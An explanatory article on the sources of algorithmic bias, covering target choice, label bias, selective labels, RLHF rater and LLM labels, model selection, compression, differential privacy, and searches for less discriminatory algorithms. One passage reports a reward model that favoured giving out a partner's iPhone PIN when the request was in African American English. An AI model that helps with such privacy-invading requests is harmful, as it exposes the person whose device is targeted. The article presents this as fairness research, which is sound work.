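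With a different target, the share of IRS audits of claimants that involve substantial business income would also rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these returns costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns, so the total cost would rise almost tenfold unless the agency did fewer audits. But the average underreporting found per audit would rise from $5,952 to $10,164, an increase far larger than the extra cost per audit.

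In 2023 the IRS said it would study whether it could check more business deductions by mail, which would make these audits cheaper. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress sets the credit's rules and the agency's budget, but does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

### When a better target leaves or widens a disparity

A target that is closer to the organisation's aim does not always produce a smaller disparity. If the IRS wants to recover as much unpaid tax as possible, total underreporting is a better target than overclaimed credits. But the model trained to predict total underreporting selected other claimants for audit at 3.8 times the rate of Black claimants. In practice, the IRS audits Black claimants at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants, so the model reversed the disparity and increased the ratio, although the gap fell from 1.96 percentage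 points to 1.26. Even if the IRS knew the true amounts, it would audit other claimants at 2.2 times the rate of Black claimants, because other claimants account for more of the largest underreported sums.

The hospital's alternative target, a count of chronic conditions, may also be flawed because it depends partly on diagnosis and so can miss illness in people who see doctors less often. Black patients in the study averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients.

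The form of the target can matter as well as its subject. A model can predict how many dollars an audit would recover or only whether it would find an error. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes tax research by Emily Black and others in which this choice greatly changed who was selected for audit. The tax research compared taxpayers by income, and Elzayn and colleagues repeated the comparison by race.

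When the aim was to find overclaimed credits, predicting the dollar amount produced a larger gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants than predicting whether the overclaim would reach $100. An agency that wanted to recover the most money in overclaimed credits would still have reason to predict the dollar amount. But when the aim was to find all underreported tax, predicting the dollar amount lowered the audit rate of Black claimants relative to that of others.

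## How does labelling create a disparity?

Labelling creates a disparity when the people or instruments that record the target make more mistakes about one group than about another. A model trained on those labels learns the mistakes. This can happen even if the organisation has chosen the right target. For example, a company may have good reason to predict fraud, but its investigators may wrongly accuse people in one group more often than in another.

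Li and colleagues define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and the truth that is more common in one group:

P(label is correct | group A) ≠ P(label is correct | group B)

The definition also covers a poorly chosen target. The formula compares only how often each group's labels are wrong, so it would show no disparity if labellers wrongly accused 5% of one group and wrongly cleared 5% of the other.

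### Why an audit can miss label bias

Suppose investigators label 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 200 people in each group have committed fraud. The investigators identify all 400 but also wrongly accuse 2% of the innocent people in group A and 10% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and labelled as fraud | 200 | 200 |
| Innocent but labelled as fraud | 16 | 80 |
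| Innocent and labelled as innocent | 784 | 720 |
| Share labelled as fraud | 21.6% | 28.0% |

A model that reproduces these labels makes no errors when an auditor checks it against them. Its actual false positive rates are 2% in group A and 10% in group B, so an innocent person in group B is five times as likely to be flagged.

The audit would also penalise a better model. A model that flagged exactly the 400 guilty people would appear to miss 7% of the fraud in group A (16 of 216) and 29% in group B (80 of 280). The auditor would conclude that the model was too lenient towards group B, and the company might reject it in favour of the model that copies the investigators' mistakes.

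The problem cannot be detected from the data alone, because investigators who made no mistakes would have produced the same labelled rates if 21.6% of group A and 28% of group B had really committed fraud. Rechecking a sample of cases with a more reliable method would distinguish the two situations.

### Why more labels can make it worse

A larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error, as Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) point out in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*. With 100,000 people in each group, the investigators would still label about 21.6% of one group and 28% of the other as fraud, and the company would only become more confident of a difference that does not exist.

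Li and colleagues used 1,471 tweets to test the effect of extra labels. Some were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. About ten crowd workers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not. For each tweet, the researchers trained on only the label from the worker most biased against the dialect. They started with 10 tweets and added 10 at a time. They treated the labels in an older dataset as correct.

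As the training set grew, the accuracy gap between tweets in the dialect and other tweets shrank when measured against the biased labels but widened when measured against the older labels. This is plausibly because a model trained on few examples cannot yet imitate its labellers closely. The biased labels also made the model look more accurate on the dialect than on other tweets, so a developer who used them to decide which group needed more data would have picked the wrong one.

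Li and colleagues chose the most biased labels on purpose, so the experiment shows what can happen and not how often it does.

### Instructions

The best-known evidence of label bias concerns the dataset that Li and colleagues took as correct. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for toxic language. The more strongly a tweet's wording suggested African American English, the more likely workers were to label it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

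The researchers then trained a model on each collection. The first model wrongly predicted "offensive" for 46.3% of the dialect tweets that the crowd workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The second model's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for the dialect and 4.5% for white-aligned English. A prediction counted as wrong only if it disagreed with the crowd workers' labels, so these figures leave out any mistakes that the models learned from those labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of disparity in all five collections they tested.

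The correlations do not prove that the labellers were wrong. The creators of the first collection had found tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, and tweets that contain those terms may not represent the dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the tweets stayed the same and the instructions changed. Separate groups of workers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets. One group received no information about the author, one saw the tweet's likely dialect, and one had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

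| Information given to workers | Could offend anyone | Offends you |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The wording of the question also mattered, since workers were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend somebody than that it offended them. The instructions therefore affected the labels, though the experiment cannot show which answers were right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

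### Who does the labelling

Labellers' beliefs can matter more than their race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and 173 to rate a larger set of 571. In the first group, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They also rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings). In the larger set, conservative labellers rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberal labellers did.

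Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white labellers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. Hiring more Black labellers might therefore do little to correct those labels. But the first group saw only five posts in the dialect and was 13% Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six harm ratings for each of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more harmful than members did, and posts about Asian people as less harmful. By the members' standard, a company that hired only outsiders to label posts would therefore remove too many posts about some groups and too few about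 others.

Not all of that 27.5% comes from group membership. Agreement among labellers was only moderate, so two panels of three would have disagreed on some posts even if all six people had belonged to the same group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out that members of a community also disagree with each other about reclaimed slurs.

Developers often cannot check who labelled their data. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that 78 of them, more than half, came with no information about the labellers' demographics. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a multilingual dataset of toxic language, does give this information. Its labellers were 17 university students and staff, 11 of whom said that they had never been the target of such language.

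### Merging disagreements, pay and time

When labellers disagree, somebody has to turn their answers into one label. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, the creators of 48 datasets used a majority vote, 27 brought in additional labellers, and nine discarded the disputed items.

A majority vote among labellers can narrow or widen a disparity, because it makes mistakes rarer when most labellers avoid them and more common when most labellers make them. In the fraud example, suppose three investigators judge each person independently, with the same error rates as before. A vote would cut the share of innocent people wrongly labelled from 2% to 0.1% in group A and from 10% to 2.8% in group B. But suppose labellers wrongly call a harmless post offensive 20% of the time when it is in standard English and 60% of the time when it is in a dialect they don't know. After a vote among three of them, the shares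 would be 10% and 65%, so the gap would grow from 40 points to about 54.

Less is known about the effects of pay and time. Li and colleagues cite research showing that incentives, task design and quality checks affect the accuracy of labels, but inaccurate labels are biased only if the errors affect some groups more than others. This could happen when workers are paid per item, because they have reason not to read the whole conversation around a post. When Suvarna and colleagues added surrounding comments to posts, the changes tended to make posts about Black people, Muslims and women look more toxic, and posts about the other groups less toxic. But they used a language model to write the comments, both harmful and harmless, so the result depends partly on what it wrote.

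### When only some people have a label

Even perfectly accurate labels can mislead if they exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Researchers call these selective labels. Loan and bail records are both examples. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Amsterdam had a similar problem with Smart Check, whose training labels came only from applications that staff had already investigated.

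*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows how such labels can make a fairness correction harm the group it should help. Suppose two groups each contain 400 applicants who would repay, 100 in each of four score bands. The lender used to approve people from all four bands in group A but only from the top two in group B. It now builds a model that approves the top two bands in both groups.

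| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Approved in the past, so the lender has labels | 400 | 200 |
| Approved by the new model | 200 | 200 |
| True positive rate, according to the labels | 50% | 100% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 50% | 50% |

The new model treats the groups equally, but in the lender's records it seems to favour group B. If the lender equalises the recorded rates by approving only the top band in group B, it approves 100 of the 400 people in group B who would repay. Its true positive rate for group B falls to 25%, half the rate for group A.

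Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, a correction of this kind still leaves a disparity against the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged. The main condition is that the earlier decision-makers gave that group less benefit of the doubt, so the members they approved were unusually strong candidates.

Selective labels can also make an audit meaningless. If an auditor checks a lender's current decisions using only the people it approved, the true positive rate is 100% in every group, because the sample contains no refusals. The measured gap between groups is then always zero, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

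An auditor can use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but this introduces another error. For the share of applicants who would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues derive:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₂ × e₂)

Here r is the share of each group that the lender refuses, and e is the average amount by which the predictions for refused applicants are too high. Suppose 70% of the first group and 60% of the second would repay, the lender refuses 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, and the predictions are 10 points too low in both. The auditor estimates that 67% and 54% would repay, a gap of 13 points instead of 10. The gap grows because the auditor relies on predictions for twice as large a share of the second group.

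A more direct remedy is to collect some of the missing labels. A lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and accept more defaults, just as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. Valdrighi and colleagues built this kind of exploration into an algorithm. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of a system that had every true label.

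### Human ratings of language models

Chatbot developers use labels that record people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single fixed preference.

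If raters disagree because their groups have different preferences, the choice of raters determines whose preference the model learns. Suppose 80% of younger raters and 40% of older raters prefer blunt answers to cautious ones. If half the raters are young, blunt answers get 60% of the votes. If only a fifth are young, they get 48%, and a model trained to follow the majority learns to give cautious answers. In both cases the model serves one group better than the other even though no rater made a mistake, so the term "label bias" does not quite fit if it means recording error.

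Age appears to affect which models people prefer. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work for Prolific, which recruited the participants.

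The evidence on dialect is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items translated by rules into African American English. All 17 were worse at picking the preferred response than on the original items, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but favoured a response that gave a PIN when the user asked in African American English.

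All 17 models also gave higher scores to the standard English responses than to the translated ones. But on 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, nine models scored the dialect significantly higher and six scored standard English higher. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to awkward translations, although the human-written texts had no prompts, which makes their scores harder to interpret. The experiment also can't show how much of the disparity came from the raters, because developers seldom disclose who their raters were.

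Removing unreliable raters also changes the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) excluded people who gave highly inconsistent answers, which flipped the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If one group answers less consistently, perhaps because the instructions are not in its first language, this filter would remove more of its votes.

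### Labels from language models

Developers increasingly replace human labellers with language models, which are faster and cheaper. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether the replacement is justified. The test replaces one of several human labels on each item with a model's label and checks whether disagreement rises by more than a set margin, 10% by default. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 with the best prompt for each.

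A model can pass this test and still misrepresent a minority. If a group makes up 10% of the human labellers, about 90% of the labels the model replaces come from other people, so its disagreements with the group barely affect the result. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models' labels on three content moderation datasets were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth, the pattern varied from model to model.

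Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group does not reliably bring its labels closer to those people would give. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that specifying more characteristics can reduce the model's agreement with human labellers. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) reports that models trained on labels from such simulated people performed worse when tested on human labels.

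Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately on the labels from each group. That requires knowing which group each labeller belongs to, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include such detail.

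## Can model-building choices create a disparity when the data stay the same?

Model-building choices can widen or narrow a disparity even when the records, target and labels stay the same. Engineers decide which errors training should minimise, which trained model to keep, how much to compress it and how to protect the privacy of the people in the records. These choices can raise the error rate for one group and lower it for another while overall accuracy barely changes.

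### Why minimising average error favours large groups

Training usually minimises the average error across all the records, so a group that supplies 90% of the records has 90% of the influence on the result. This causes no disparity if one rule suits everyone, but it can if the same facts mean different things in different groups and the model has to compromise.

Suppose a lender has records of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, with credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both. People in group A repay if they score at least 60. People in group B repay if they score at least 40, because the score ignores the rent that many of them pay on time. The lender's model uses only the credit score and applies one threshold to everyone:

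| Threshold | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 180 (20%) | 0 | 180 (18%) |
| 50 | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 60 | 0 | 20 (20%) | 20 (2%) |

Training selects a threshold of 60, so the model wrongly refuses 20 people in group B and makes no mistakes about group A. If training instead minimised the higher of the two groups' error rates, it would select 50. The groups would then have equal error rates, but the model would make 100 mistakes instead of 20. Adding rent payments as a feature might avoid this trade-off, if the lender has records of them.

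Group B can be disadvantaged even when it is nearly as large as group A. With 510 people in group A and 490 in group B, a threshold of 60 would still produce the fewest errors.

### The metric that picks the final model

Which of several trained models engineers keep depends on the metric they use to compare them. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, discuss three invented models for detecting skin cancer, taken from an earlier survey:

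| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

An engineer who ranks these models by overall accuracy would choose model 1, which has a gap of 10 points. One who ranks them by accuracy for women would choose model 2, and one who ranks them by the size of the gap would choose model 3, which is the least accurate for both sexes. Most people in the survey called model 1 the fairest. Forde and colleagues point out that model 2 might be the better choice for breast cancer, which is much more common in women. Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the models, because it does not distinguish missed cancers from false alarms.

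They also trained a real model, CheXNet, which detects diseases in chest X-rays, 50 times with the same images and settings. They changed only the random seed, a number that here determined the order in which the computer processed the images. They measured overall performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. For any one condition, the AUC varied by at most 0.023 across the 50 models, so an engineer who compared only AUCs would have thought the models almost interchangeable. But the gap between men's and women's true positive rates varied by as much as 22.6 percentage points.

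Some of that variation may come from the thresholds, which Forde and colleagues set separately for each model. Small samples are another problem, because the study included any condition with more than 50 test cases in each sex. With 50 patients of each sex and a true positive rate of 50%, chance would typically move the measured gap by about 10 percentage points. The experiment shows that models with similar AUCs can treat the same patients differently, but the model with the smallest gap in the study might not have the smallest gap with new patients.

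### Shrinking a model

Companies compress models to make them run faster or fit on a phone. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Pruning deletes the weights that matter least, while quantization keeps them all but stores each one less precisely.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Pruning 95% of its weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the model labelled blond) rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. The researchers attribute the difference to the rarity of blond men, who appeared in 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women.

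These percentages are relative to the original rates, which were very different:

| | False positive rate before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Younger people | 2.59% | 2.68% |
| Older people | 3.18% | 4.33% |

In percentage points, the gap between men and women narrowed slightly, from 3.2 to 3.0, because men had started with a much lower rate. The result for age is clearer evidence that pruning can widen a disparity, since older people already had the higher rate and their gap with younger people grew from 0.6 points to 1.6.

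Whether pruning adds bias also depends on the method. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that engineers can remove up to 90% of a network's weights without adding bias if they prune across the whole network and give it extra training.

More recent experiments test language models, which are often quantized. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 tests of social bias. On one test of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the average score did not change significantly, because switches in the two directions largely cancelled out. The original model's uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as its confident ones.

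The average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Across the quantized versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. Storing weights in 8 bits changed average bias scores significantly in about 2% of comparisons, while the 4-bit methods did so in 9% to 13%.

Most of these tests measure stereotypes or offensive answers, not decisions like whether to approve a loan. Hua and colleagues found negligible changes in the average scores on the two tests that asked models to predict a person's income or whether they would default. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports larger changes on a similar income test, at least for one model. Before compression, the shares of men and women that Llama 3.1 8B predicted to have high incomes differed by 6.1 points. One 8-bit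 method raised the gap to 13.8 points and another lowered it to 0.6.

The test had only 200 questions, so if half concerned women, the rise to 13.8 points represents about eight answers. In the other three models, most changes were small enough to be due to chance. Both studies used models with at most 14 billion weights, and the much larger models that leading companies now offer may respond differently to compression. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the number of bits which way the gap in Llama would move, so a company has to repeat its audit after compressing a model.

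### Protecting privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this risk by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. For any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set of possible models M:

P(the first dataset produces a model in M) ≤ e^ε × P(the second does) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. Engineers usually achieve it by changing how training works:

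1. For each record, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that would reduce the model's error on that record.
2. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no record has too much influence.
3. It adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It averages the results over a batch of records and adjusts the weights.

Differentially private training clips gradients and adds noise, and both steps can hurt a rare group. A model learns common patterns first, so records of rare ones keep producing large errors and long gradients. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits, using about 6,000 images of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient was 12 units long for the 8s and less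 than 3 for the common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 would leave a gradient of length 3 with a third of its length and one of length 12 with a twelfth. A typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so noise could easily outweigh what remained of their gradients.

With ordinary training, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, a common digit. With clipping and noise, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s by 4 points, to 93%, and so did noise alone, but the two together lowered it by 20 points. Longer training did not close the gap.

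Later results are less uniform. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two datasets about people, private training did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority. One explanation is that a group's loss of accuracy depends more on its gradients than on its size. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) cites research that linked greater loss of accuracy to groups with larger gradients, and a small group may not have larger gradients if its members are easy to classify.

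Engineers can also adjust the clipping limit. Because the noise is proportional to the limit, halving the limit halves the noise for the same level of privacy. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that a lower limit could delay the point at which noise widens the accuracy gap, even though clipping shortens the rare group's gradients.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

The X-ray experiment is an example of model multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform about equally well but treat individuals or groups differently. Multiplicity is possible because accuracy counts errors without regard to who bears them. Suppose two groups each contain 500 applicants, 250 of whom are qualified, and two models each make 100 errors:

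| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Selection rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 wrongly selected | 50 wrongly rejected | 60% and 40% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 25 wrongly selected, 25 wrongly rejected | 25 wrongly selected, 25 wrongly rejected | 50% and 50% | 90% |

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) used three common methods to train thousands of models on each of three public datasets, which covered income, employment and mortgages. Accuracy usually differed by less than 5 percentage points between the best and worst models, but the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often differed by about 20 points.

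That range spans the extremes of a very large number of models. Part of it also comes from differences in the training records, because Hays and colleagues trained the models on different random subsets of the data. Those subsets came from samples of only 3,000 people, while a lender may have hundreds of thousands of records or more. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger samples to vary less.

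### Was the disparity avoidable?

If a company uses model 1, some of the disparity seems avoidable, because model 2 could have given it the same accuracy with a smaller gap. Under the US legal test, an available alternative like this can decide a case. But the inference holds only if the smaller gap is real and persists when the company uses model 2.

As with d-hacking, part of the best model's apparent improvement is luck. If the true gaps and the measurement errors both follow bell curves and are independent, the share that will persist is:

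(spread of true gaps)² ÷ [(spread of true gaps)² + (typical measurement error)²]

Suppose a company trains 100 models whose true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, and its measurements of those gaps are typically off by 4 points. The model with the smallest measured gap will appear to be about 11 points below average, but only a fifth of that improvement, about 2 points, will be real. If the company tested the models on 16 times as many people, the typical error would fall to 1 point and the chosen model's real improvement would rise to about 4.5 points.

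*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, by Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, tests how much of a gain can remain on new data. The table uses US census records to compare the model with the smallest gap, out of 100, to the average of all 100. Values are in hundredths. "Utility" is a score that rewards true positives and penalises false positives.

| Kind of model | What varied between the 100 models | Change in disparity | Change in utility |
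|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Sample of training records | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Logistic regression | Sample of training records | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest | Sample of training records | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Random forest | Random seed only | −0.6 | +1.3 |

All four reductions in disparity were statistically significant, and the chosen random forests were also more useful than average. On a smaller set of German credit records, which had little disparity to begin with, none of the reductions was significant.

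The avoidable part of a disparity can therefore be real but much smaller than a single test suggests. Changing only the seed removed about half a percentage point of the disparity. Even a reduction that holds up on fresh records may disappear when the company uses the model on different applicants, as happened when Black, Gillis and Hall moved mortgage models from one county to another.

### How to search for a less discriminatory algorithm

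A less discriminatory algorithm serves the same purpose about as well as another with a smaller disparity. A basic search has six steps:

1. The company chooses a measure of disparity and the lowest performance it will accept.
2. It divides its records into a training set, an evaluation set and a test set.
3. It trains many models on the first set, varying the seed, the sample of records, the features or the kind of model.
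4. It discards any model that performs too poorly.
5. It keeps the remaining model with the smallest disparity on the evaluation set.
6. It measures that model's disparity once more on the test set and reports the result.

Retraining at random is simple but explores only models similar to the first. Engineers can also steer training towards a smaller gap by changing the objective function:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap in selection rates

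When λ is zero, training minimizes only the prediction loss. Raising λ gives more weight to reducing the gap, even if prediction loss rises. Hays and colleagues tried another steering method, from the Fairlearn toolkit, which shifted the whole range of models towards smaller gaps. The models still varied considerably, so retraining remained useful.

### When has a company searched enough?

Another model might always be better, so lenders have complained that a search has no natural end. Hays and colleagues treat it as an optimal stopping problem, in which somebody has to decide when looking further is no longer worth the cost. The company first decides how large a reduction in disparity would justify training one more model. It stops when the expected reduction falls below that amount:

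expected reduction = chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The company knows neither figure, but it can calculate an upper limit for each. The improvement cannot exceed the best gap found so far, because a gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, the limit on the chance of beating the best one is:

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here α is the risk, say 5%, that the limit will be wrong at any point in the search. The company can check after every model without increasing that risk. If the best gap so far is 10 percentage points, the limits are:

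| Models trained | Limit on the chance that the next is better | Limit on the expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.8% | 0.18 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

A company that would train another model only if it expected that model to reduce the disparity by at least 0.1 points could stop after about 1,000 models and show a court the calculation. If it stopped after 60, the court could ask why it put so little value on reducing the disparity.

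In experiments where Hays and colleagues knew the true distribution of gaps, the expected gain from training another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10. Because its limits are conservative, their method generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data. The extra training cost them little, since they trained about 4 million small models for an estimated $165. Each attempt would cost a company far more with a large neural network.

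The method assumes that the company draws every model independently from a fixed procedure, so it does not cover engineers who use each result to decide what to try next. It also shows only that the company has exhausted that procedure. A company could stop at the right time and still miss a better model that uses different features.

### What an outsider can establish

A plaintiff who has to prove that an alternative exists rarely has the employer's model, its training data or enough computing power to build one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating, without building the alternative, what the employer could have achieved.

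Their method estimates the Pareto frontier, the curve that gives the lowest prediction loss possible for each size of gap. A model far from this curve could have had a smaller gap with the same loss. The complainant would work it out as follows:

1. Obtain test data and a small sample of the training data, and find out how large the employer's model is and how many records the employer used to train it.
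2. Train small models with different values of λ, and plot each one's loss against its gap.
3. Fit a curve through the best results, using a formula with seven unknown constants.
4. Use the formula to predict the curve for a model as large as the employer's.
5. Compare the employer's model with that curve.

Suppose the employer's model has a 10-point gap, and the curve predicts that a model of that size could reach the same loss with a 6-point gap. The complainant then has evidence that 4 points of the gap were avoidable and a reason to ask the court for more access.

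Cen and colleagues argue that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit the formula, because it has seven constants, but their own experiments used 100 values of λ with three runs of each. The predicted curves matched the results closely, but all the data were synthetic. Several different sets of constants fitted the same points, so the two sides in a real case could extrapolate to different curves. A court might also refuse to accept a prediction that a model exists as proof of a usable alternative.

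Another approach is to test whether the available data are consistent with there being no better alternative model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test for this. A model counts as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for each group, which rules out narrowing a gap by making predictions worse for one of them.

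### Limits of the concept

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm. A rule could select exactly the qualified people in a company's original records and select everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the original records and have no disparity among the later applicants, but it would be useless for the next applicant. A complex model can exploit the available records in less obvious ways.

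Developers test models on records they have held back to check that the results hold for new applicants. In a lawsuit, the complainant may have seen all the records while looking for an alternative model with a smaller disparity, so none are left for a fair test. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that a court ask whether it is reasonable to expect the alternative to be as accurate as the company's model and have a significantly smaller disparity on future applicants. A judge would have more reason to doubt a complicated neural network than a simple model of the same kind as the company's.

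Suppose two models looked equally good during development, the company picked one, and a year of applications then showed that the other would have had a smaller gap. That is a good reason to switch models, but weak evidence that the company chose badly at the time.

Accuracy does not always explain a disparity, though companies sometimes argue that it makes one inevitable. Suppose that 60% of one group of 500 people and 40% of another group of 500 are qualified. A perfect model would select people at those rates, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points. Closing the gap would require at least 100 mistakes among the 1,000 people, so a model with no gap could be at most 90% accurate. If the company's model is 80% accurate, this limit does not explain its disparity. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows who is qualified, so it does not show that anyone could build the 90% model.

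Finding the *least* discriminatory algorithm is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find an algorithm as close to the least discriminatory one as it liked. Computing time is therefore a poor excuse for missing a large improvement, though no company has full information.

### How large are these effects beside better data?

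Most of these results are compatible with LeCun's view that data are the main source of bias, since rarity in the training data explains much of the harm from pruning and privacy noise. In the digit experiment, accuracy on the 8s depended on how many images of them the model had learned from, with or without privacy protection. More data would probably also make retrained models more alike, so searching among them would reduce disparity less. On fresh census records, searches removed between 0.6 and 4.5 points of disparity. A company with poor records of one group might reduce disparity more by improving those records.

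None of these experiments compared the best available change to the model with a realistic improvement in the data on the same task, so they cannot show which matters more. The effects can also overlap. In the digit experiment, removing clipping and noise raised accuracy on the 8s from 77% to 97%, and adding back the missing images, of which there were more than 5,000, would probably have closed most of the same gap.

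Changing the model can be more practical than improving the data, even if better data would help more. A lender can retrain a small model in seconds but may wait years to learn whether a new group of borrowers repays. To compare the two approaches, the lender could train models on its old records and on improved ones, search for a less discriminatory algorithm with each set, and test all the models on the same new applicants.

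## How can the way a system is used create a disparity?

Two organisations can use the same model and produce different disparities, because each decides which scores lead to action, whom to run the system on and what staff do with the results. UK police, for example, use facial recognition to compare a person's face with a watchlist, a set of images of people they are looking for. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and disregards any score below a threshold, which the police can adjust.

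### How a threshold changes the gap and the ratio

Most people who walk past a police camera are not on the watchlist, so any alert about them is a false match. False matches are more common in some groups. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) shows that, among white, African American and Asian faces, photographs of two different women tend to get higher similarity scores than photographs of two different men. A single threshold therefore produces more false matches among women.

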